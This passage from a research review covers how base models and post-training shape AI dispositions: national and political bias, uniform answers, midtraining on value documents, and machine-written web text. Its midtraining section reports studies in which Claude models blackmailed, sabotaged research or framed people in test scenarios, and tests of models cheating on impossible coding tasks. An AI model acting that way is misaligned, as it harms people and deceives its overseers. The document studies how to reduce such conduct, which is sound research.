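Researchers can ask a base model and the assistant its developer made from it the same questions, and attribute differences in their answers to post-training. Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 was an early example. Such comparisons are easy to run on open models because their developers often publish both versions.

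Comparing a model before and after post-training can mislead because a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions. Suppose a base model would support a policy 80 per cent of the time if it handled the question properly, but it does so in only a quarter of cases and otherwise chooses between support and opposition at random. It then supports the policy in 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50, or 57.5 per cent of its answers. If post-training only taught it to handle every question properly, support would rise to 80 per cent, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that post-training had created the preference.

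A released base model may already have learned from assistants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

### Which country a model sides with

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this design to test the common assumption that a model's national bias comes from its corpus. They compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each of their 79 scenarios describes a clash between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the pilot was lost. They filled in 28 pairs of countries and asked the models, in English, French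 and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably.

They scored each answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answer letters. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, since a model that favours China should switch its answer. Only 31 scenarios produced the switch reliably enough to be used in the main results. A looser rule kept 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the effects.

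| Chinese model | China's score, base model | China's score, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |

With English prompts, post-training moved Qwen from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven families, all except Yi, therefore shifted towards their maker's side. Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral, although the lowest of the six, at −0.73, gives odds of about two to one against China. They exclude GLM's base model because they suspect it had already been trained on assistant-style data.

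Seven families are too few for a firm conclusion. If each had shifted in a random direction, at least six would have shifted the same way in 16 of 128 possible outcomes (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. The Mistral pair is hard to interpret because its base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent in English. Without Mistral and GLM, four of the remaining five families moved towards their maker's side, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5 per cent of the time.

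"Maker's side" is also a loose description. Mistral is French, but its assistant scored France at −1.46 in English and above zero only in French (+0.45).

Qwen is the strongest case. Its preference persisted when it was told to be neutral, though its score on the first question fell from 3.09 to 1.37. The preference also extended to invented countries, with scores of +0.88 for the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and −1.03 for the English-sounding Bretherland. But when Qwen first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its score fell to +0.84 and its final choices were almost evenly split.

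Bladon and Bent accept that a forced choice may miss preferences a base model already has, so they can't tell in general whether post-training creates a bias or makes it measurable. They think Qwen's results favour the view that post-training creates it, since the base model put 99.8 per cent of its probability on the two answer letters. However, a model can choose a letter without taking proper account of the scenario. Alibaba also used assistants to prepare the corpus, so this base model is a poor guide to what unfiltered web text would have taught it.

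### Left and right in the data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the political leaning of both training text and models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, and found political stances in most base models. They sampled documents from the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and from Olmo 3's post-training data. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the text used for pretraining and midtraining, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 for example conversations and 4.5 for pairs of better and worse answers, although a smaller share of that data was political.

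They next scored the data on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration:

stance = (S − O)/(S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it, so 60 supporting and 20 opposing documents give 0.5. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They used 72 versions of each prompt and collected 30 answers to each version. They then calculated how closely each model's eight stances matched those of its training text.

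| Model | Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Pretraining corpus | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, after example conversations | The conversations | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, after pairs of answers | The pairs | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, base | Pretraining corpus | 0.88 |
| Pythia, base | Pretraining corpus | 0.66 (not significant) |

Olmo's base model showed the same tendency as its later versions, but more weakly. This suggests that the tendency came from pretraining and that post-training strengthened it.

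The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on eight points and the stances of the pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's stances might therefore match a corpus it was never trained on almost as well as the one it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown an association but not causation.

Other comparisons found little political lean in base models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places three base models near the American centre, with a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. It places their post-trained versions close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also finds a lean near zero in base models, but with large uncertainty because their answers were poor. A weak lean diluted by random answers, as in the hypothetical case above, could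 explain all of these base-model results.

The format of a test affects the finished models' scores too. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an assistant that wrote balanced text in response to all 84 political prompts, and argues that tests that require a model to agree or disagree may create the left-wing lean they measure. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) allowed neutral answers, and their share rose from 3.1 per cent in Gemma's base model to 22.1 per cent in its assistant. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study that found little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when the only clue to race was African American English.

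### Where uniform answers come from

Assistants tend to give similar answers even to questions with no right answer. When Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the replies fell into two groups, a larger one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver. Researchers often attribute this similarity to post-training, because base models write more varied text.

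Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced the uniformity to base models. They briefly post-trained a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to lay out a metaphor but covered none of the five test topics. The model still favoured a particular image for each of four of those topics.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers. The model did not pick up food images that it had not produced before, such as time as a sandwich. Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training can amplify such habits but not introduce them. Their follow-up shows that this is too strong, since the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies. Unlikely answers need more training,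 which fits the formal accounts of how a pretraining prior persists.

The base models could also produce uniform answers. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", Llama's base model called time a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and Olmo 3's called it a thief in 85 per cent. A plainer prompt produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. Post-training may therefore make the model respond as if every prompt began with that opening. The researchers didn't examine the corpora, so the base models could have learned the pattern from human clichés or from text written by AI assistants on the web.

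Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked a similar habit through each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They asked the model 4,442 questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, then put the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

| Share of questions with a favourite answer | Base model | After the first stage of post-training | Finished model |
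|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite across situations | 9.8% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Favourite only in the original wording | 8.0% | 25.0% | 38.9% |

After the first stage, the most stable favourites matched the base model's top answer 62 per cent of the time, and the least stable ones 21 per cent. A before-and-after test that uses a single wording would therefore make post-training appear to have a large effect, most of which disappears when the situation changes. Bladon and Bent, however, tried three other wordings of their question on Qwen and Mistral, and the direction of each model's bias stayed the same.

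### Effects of post-training that nobody wrote

Post-training can change a disposition without anyone intending it. Bladon and Bent's results can't show whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or the preference was a side effect of training for something else.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same Llama 3 base model on two popular collections of example conversations. Training on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written tasks, left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both collections are general-purpose, so a developer choosing between them would also be choosing a stance on immigration, probably without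 knowing it.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) got a broader effect from much less text. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry, academic prose that leaned right or left. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning data moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved it 0.17 to the left. Fifty examples of workplace advice that emphasized diversity moved it 0.15 to the left.

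The effect extended to the literal meanings of "left" and "right". In questions about physical directions, the original model chose right over left 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 49 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and 36 per cent after training on left-leaning economics.

Putting five of the 200 training examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt generally shifted its answers in the same direction as training on them did, but by less. The model had therefore already linked views on economics with views on other subjects, and it most likely learned those links from the pretraining corpus. If so, the 200 examples specified a position on economics, and the accompanying opinions on crime and the environment came from the corpus.

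The size of the effect varied a lot. In the open model Gemma 3, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved GPT-4.1's leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. Commercial post-training uses far more varied data, which may dilute the effect further.

### Reconciling the findings on national bias

Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias originates in post-training, whereas Waight and colleagues argue that state-controlled media in the corpus already influences commercial models. These conclusions conflict less than they seem, partly because the teams measured different dispositions. Waight's team asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system, the subjects where it had found the most scripted text. Bladon and Bent asked about disputes between countries and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang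 and Hong Kong. A model could learn from its corpus to praise the Communist Party without learning to take China's side against Canada over a maritime border.

The added propaganda had its strongest effect in Chinese, while Bladon and Bent's main figures come from English prompts. Their Chinese results are closer to what Waight's team would predict. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81, and post-training did not reliably widen the gap. If the direction were random, all seven would lean the same way about 1.6 per cent of the time. The gap may come from the corpus, but it may also come from the translations, because Bladon and Bent had Claude write the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

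Adding text to a model is a different test from comparing two of its checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training). The numbers in this invented example are scores in favour of China.

| | Ordinary corpus | State media added |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 |
| After identical post-training | 0 | +1 |

Bladon and Bent's method compares the two models in one column, so in the right-hand column it would attribute the +1 to post-training. The propaganda experiment compared the models in the bottom row, which would attribute the same +1 to the corpus. Both attributions would be right, because the bias appears only when that corpus and post-training are combined. Similarly, the comments that Minder and colleagues added to a corpus hardly affected the base model but changed the assistant made from it.

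Researchers have to vary both pretraining and finetuning to separate their effects. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did so in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, which covers 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They finetuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three runs of each combination. The resulting patterns of bias clustered more by base model (0.104) than by instruction data (0.028), on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. Even the higher score indicates weak clustering, and the base models differed in design as well as in corpus.

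The cleanest way to study national bias would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes state media, then give one copy of each a Chinese company's post-training and another copy a Western company's.

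## Midtraining experiments: when values taught by documents survive

Pretraining a model again is expensive, and developers often discover a bad disposition only after pretraining ends. Midtraining on a few hundred million tokens of documents about good conduct would be a cheaper remedy. If a model falls back on what it learned from its corpus, adding these documents late might change what it falls back on. Anthropic reports that this works. OpenAI found little consistent effect outside a narrow test. An independent group produced a strong effect, then mostly erased it with 164 examples.

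### What Anthropic tested and what it inferred

Kutasov and colleagues blamed the blackmail by Claude 4 models on a gap in safety training that left the models to fall back on their pretraining prior. Much of their evidence comes from attempts to fix the behaviour.

The researchers first trained on scenarios that were nearly identical to the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and could reach it unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival system. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

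Next, the researchers generated the replies with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In these replies, the assistant reasoned about the ethics of the choice instead of just passing over the chance to misbehave. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent, although the transcripts still showed an assistant declining to misbehave. Training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent.

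A much smaller dataset of conversations, totalling 3 million tokens, did equally well. In each conversation, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant has no decision of its own to make. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. A small amount of well-made post-training could therefore remove nearly all of the measured misconduct, whatever the corpus had taught. This is evidence against the resistance version of the thesis, at least for this behaviour.

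The researchers also tried to change the prior. They trained base models on synthetic documents, then gave them brief general chat training. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing the constitution. Others were stories in which AIs behaved well and the narration gave their reasons. The stories did not target blackmail, yet training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. (The 65 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 22, which averages three tests on a finished model.) The blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers added constitution documents, up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried.

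Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chat did. Models trained on the same material rewritten as questions and answers recalled it less accurately and made more things up. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while unfamiliar claims in an assistant's replies may teach them that the assistant invents things.

To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But all the tasks in this run rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. They say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

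Comparing models trained with and without the documents tests whether the documents reduce blackmail. The researchers also tested the supposed gap in safety training. When they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to the harmlessness tasks, behaviour on the blackmail-style tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. The test with other AI names shows that the Claude character restrains the model.

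The claim that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail is an inference. Testing it would mean pretraining again without the fiction, since good documents might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues also doubt that training in other skills encouraged the blackmail, partly because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning run consisted of harmlessness tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training in coding or tool use.

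Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which did not blackmail anyone in the company's tests. Anthropic changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so the improvement in released models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs face a dilemma and choose well or badly. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose well, the second trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding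 and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training, which could have amplified or hidden the documents' effect.

On the multiple-choice questions that inspired the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. All three models scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps shrank further on the textbook questions, which were slightly less closely related to the documents.

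The pattern did not hold in ordinary conversation. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, including tests of deception and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, while the model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test. On tasks that used software tools, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

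Training on either set of documents did at least as well as training on neither in every chat test. OpenAI suggests that text about misalignment may make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. Anthropic compared its stories with a baseline that had no extra documents, so if OpenAI is right, some of Anthropic's gain could also come from the subject matter rather than the good examples. OpenAI's blackmail result is more consistent with Anthropic's, because the good examples worked better than the bad ones in that test.

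The researchers call these early negative results. They tried only one kind of document, and they think that more text, or adding it earlier, might work better.

### A shipping charter and 164 contrary examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that controlled exactly what the later training taught. The team, mostly from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, invented a world where AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. A clerk can follow a charter or choose the cheapest crew. The charter excludes unqualified crews, then favours those that have had less work, and never mentions cost. Because the world is fictional, the model can't have read about it before.

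The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. Token counts include repeated passes over the same documents. After general instruction training, each copy was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit rule always led to the same crew, so the examples did not favour either rule. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the rules led to different crews and the answer followed one of them.

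The table shows how often each copy chose the charter's crew when the two rules disagreed.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The results in the ambiguous column strongly support the default version of the thesis. Where fine-tuning gave no guidance, documents moved the model from 37 per cent to either 90 or 5 per cent. But 164 fine-tuning examples then undid nearly all of the charter documents' effect. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens only raised the rate at which the model followed the charter from 13 to 17 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with any simple account, such as elasticity, in which the larger body of text determines the model's behaviour.

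The 13 per cent is weaker evidence against midtraining than it looks, because the profit rule fits all 8,192 examples in that version and the charter fits only 8,028. A learner that weighs the evidence sensibly should therefore switch to the profit rule. A developer may still want midtraining to withstand a few mistaken examples, because real post-training data contains them. In another version, 10 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared, even though the evidence for the two rules was balanced.

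Baines and colleagues say that 2 per cent of contrary examples reversed the preference in either direction. Their figures for the profit-trained model don't quite support this. With 2 per cent of examples favouring the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew more often (46 per cent) than the charter's (38 per cent). The control model, given the same examples, chose the charter's crew 77 per cent of the time. In that case the documents kept a large influence despite later training against them, as the resistance version predicts. The smaller models showed no resistance, and the researchers trained most model versions only once, so chance may have played a part.

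An evaluator who only talked to the two charter-trained models would not have noticed that one had switched to pursuing profit. Its answers showed as much knowledge of the charter as the other model's, and expressed a preference for following rules over making money about as often.

### Rules that fine-tuning never showed

Developers can't demonstrate every situation an assistant will meet, so midtraining is most useful if it teaches rules that later examples leave out. To test whether it does, Baines and colleagues withheld two of the charter's seven rules from the fine-tuning examples. One of the withheld rules bars a crew that has already made three runs that week. This time all the examples followed the charter.

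After charter midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed the withheld rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the control. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, followed them 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for its control. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. Midtraining therefore improved adherence to rules that fine-tuning had left out, but the models still followed those rules far less reliably than the ones taught by example.

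About half of the charter documents included a case worked through to its answer. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two withheld rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In another test, on a 12-billion-parameter model, they removed the worked cases for every rule and then fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. The full set of documents raised charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent, while descriptions alone raised them only to 37 per cent. Much of what midtraining taught may therefore have come from demonstrations written as documents.

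The team also invented a programming language, "Python 4", with odd rules such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. After midtraining on 200 million tokens about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the rules in 75 per cent of the problems that called for them. Fine-tuning on programs that didn't need those four rules reduced this to 50 per cent, even though none of the programs contradicted the rules. Training on part of the specification apparently made the model less likely to follow the rest.

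Charter documents had a weaker effect after reinforcement learning than after learning from examples. In a version of Google's Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, they raised the rate of choices that followed the charter by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases. A version that reasoned first often narrowed down the crews using the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

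### Model Spec Midtraining

Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues published in 2026, trains a model on documents about its specification before fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes this as teaching the reasons behind behaviours so that later training generalises better. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to American values. The fine-tuning examples showed only the liking for cream cheese, to test whether the model would pick up the broader value.

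When Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models, they separated two possible effects. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, or they might change what it learns from the cream cheese examples. The second effect is

interaction = (both − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model agrees with 40 per cent of pro-American statements at first, 50 per cent after the documents, 40 per cent after the fine-tuning and 65 per cent after both. The documents add 25 points with the fine-tuning and 10 without it, so the interaction is 15 points. Of the twelve interactions that Baines and colleagues measured, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. The model with the strongest effect for American values showed none for affordability. The documents made three models more pro-American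 without the cream cheese examples than with them.

The method's results on misconduct held up better. Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported that Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68 per cent of blackmail-style tests, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on good examples, and 5 per cent when midtraining preceded the fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got 67, 48 and 3 per cent.

They then trained their own versions and replaced some good examples with bad ones. With 2 per cent bad examples, misconduct rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the midtrained model, but reached 65 per cent without midtraining. The documents gave protection here, unlike the charter documents, perhaps because the other 98 per cent of the examples actively supported the specification. At 20 per cent bad examples, the midtrained model's misconduct rate was back at 67 per cent. Qwen3-32B returned to its original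 rate only when bad examples reached 80 per cent.

### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training hardly touches. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained as an assistant, and trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents that link this compassion with being a good AI assistant. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Another model scored the copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

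| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was uneven from the start, because the document-trained model had learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the comparison model from 0.19 million. The documents may still have had some effect after the gap closed, since the comparison model had also trained on pro-animal text and its score rose. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and that difference survived further instruction training. In the first comparison, though, the document-trained model's score fell from 76.8 to about 50 per cent,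 which shows that training on unrelated material can weaken a value.

*Alignment Pretraining* found that values persisted much more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents to a finished assistant while the other study worked on a base model. But when they added the documents to Llama's base model and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, the compassion scores again fell sharply, which makes this explanation less convincing.

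### Why the reports disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI both used more than 300 million tokens, so the amount of text can't explain why Anthropic succeeded where OpenAI mostly didn't. But OpenAI's documents showed various fictional AIs picking one of two actions, while many of Anthropic's were about Claude by name and discussed its principles at length. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents saying AI assistants are compassionate worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI, so it may matter whether a model can connect the text with its own role.

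Making good documents is also hard. A team at Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits and spent many weeks without a positive result from midtraining, which often damaged the model's abilities. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of the team's safety tests, while fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on all of them. The documents that worked explained how a trait showed in Gemini's actions, why it mattered and when to set it aside, though the team didn't test these features separately. The team also had more success starting from a pretrained model than from a finished one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) supports that choice, reporting that adding synthetic documents to a finished model makes its preferences less coherent.

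The experiments differed more in their later training than in their documents. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, OpenAI's taught reasoning with no safety component, and the shipping experiment's included examples that contradicted the documents. The documents' effect was most durable where later training agreed with them and weakest where it contradicted them. Results were mixed where later training did neither. Ambiguous shipping examples preserved the charter's effect, but unrelated instructions eroded compassion for animals.

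Training a model on documents can sometimes change what it learns from later harmful fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs misbehave only in a specially marked setting. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the mark and tested it without. On six broader tests, it misbehaved 17 per cent of the time on average, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no documents. The effect was not reliable in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Simply telling the model in the training prompt to give dangerous advice worked at least as well.

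The results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training documents. OpenAI's documents had a clear effect on questions close to them and no consistent effect further away, so a study that used only the multiple-choice questions would have reported a success. Anthropic's blackmail tests differed greatly from its stories in subject and format, which makes its result more impressive. But it is hard to judge by reading how different a test is from the training documents. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one carried over to the other. For similarity in the network's internal activity, the correlation was 0.45.

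OpenAI's model also had less room to improve than Anthropic's. It scored well on the multiple-choice questions without any documents, while Anthropic's model started with a 65 per cent blackmail rate. Timing may add to the difference. Minder and colleagues found that adding their comments from the start of pretraining worked better than adding them in midtraining, and that this advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, especially on harder tests. Corrections made in midtraining might therefore do relatively less for the largest models.

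The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a more capable model may recognise such documents as fabrications, because nothing else in its corpus refers to them, and come to mistrust the developers who planted them. None of the experiments above tested for this. Anthropic's stories were at least openly fictional, so a model that recognised them as invented would not have discovered a deception.

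## Model-written text in the crawl and its effect on later models

Developers know which synthetic documents they have commissioned for a corpus, but a crawl also brings in text that models wrote for other people. This text is usually unlabelled and includes product descriptions, blog posts and forum answers. If later models learn from it, the habits of one generation of models become part of the unwritten specification for the next.

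### How much of the crawl models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They found that the share of pages with text written or revised by a model was close to zero before 2022 and about 24 per cent by August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

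Detection software flags some human writing and misses some machine writing, so the share of pages it flags isn't the share that models wrote. If p is the true share, then

share flagged = (share of model-written pages caught) × p + (share of human pages wrongly flagged) × (1 − p)

If a detector flags 25 per cent of all pages, including 70 per cent of model-written pages and 5 per cent of human-written ones, then p, the share of pages that are model-written, is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 31 per cent.

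Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from 30 snapshots made before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5 per cent of the pages that combined English with another language. They also ran it on text known to come from models to measure how much it missed. It detected 72 per cent of the texts in one large English collection, but only 36 per cent of texts in other languages. Their statistical model combines these rates and lets them differ between groups of pages.

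The share of model-written text varies widely between sites. For August 2026, it is estimated at 11.6 per cent on the few hundred sites with the highest PageRank, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The estimate is 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and about 6 per cent for American universities and government bodies. The two least connected groups of sites account for 79 per cent of the increase since the end of 2021, but they also hold 70 per cent of the pages.

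The stated uncertainty range, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, is too narrow because it assumes that Open Pangram's error rates changed only once, after 2021. In a pilot that let them change gradually, the final estimate fell anywhere between 9 and 22 per cent, because a rise in flags can mean either more model-written text or more false alarms. The estimate also depends mostly on Open Pangram, since a second detector, meant as an independent check, flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged.

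### Why other studies give different figures

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, and got a much lower figure. In a sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed signs of AI authorship.

| Study | Pages counted | Corrected for detector errors? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
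| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | Yes | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | No | 35% |

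Part of the gap between 33 and 10 per cent comes from the choice of pages. Visokay's team stripped out menus and other boilerplate and discarded pages with little text left, which removed about 42 per cent of what Common Crawl had fetched. Pew's researchers kept such pages. The two teams also set the detector differently. Pew's version wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 per cent in Visokay's study. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their version would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages if they counted as Pew did. That whole range is above Pew's 10 per cent, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

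Both 35 per cent figures describe new pages, but a crawl also includes old pages that no language model could have written. If 35 per cent of recent pages are model-written and recent pages make up 29 per cent of the crawl, the overall share is 10 per cent. That would reconcile Pew Research Center's two results, but Pew found a publication date on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages and warns that these aren't a random selection.

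Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took the Internet Archive's earliest copy of each page in their sample and tested its longest paragraph. They used one page per site, so every site counted equally, regardless of size. Their figure matches Pew's partly by coincidence, since the two samples have different dates and count different things.

The model-written share of the crawl can keep rising even if people's use of models stops growing, because new pages gradually replace old ones. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite in which the model-written share of new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026, while the share in the crawl was growing faster than before. Publishers of human-written pages also raise the share when they block crawlers. If 20 of 100 crawled pages are model-written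 and publishers block 20 of the human-written ones, the share rises from 20 to 25 per cent without any new pages.

### What the new text is like

Dolezal and colleagues found that the model-written pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others. They found no significant evidence that the spread of model-written text had made the web less accurate or more uniform in style, although most Americans they surveyed believed it had done both. The comparison did not control for subject matter. If businesses use models mainly for advertising, those pages would be positive even if people had written them.

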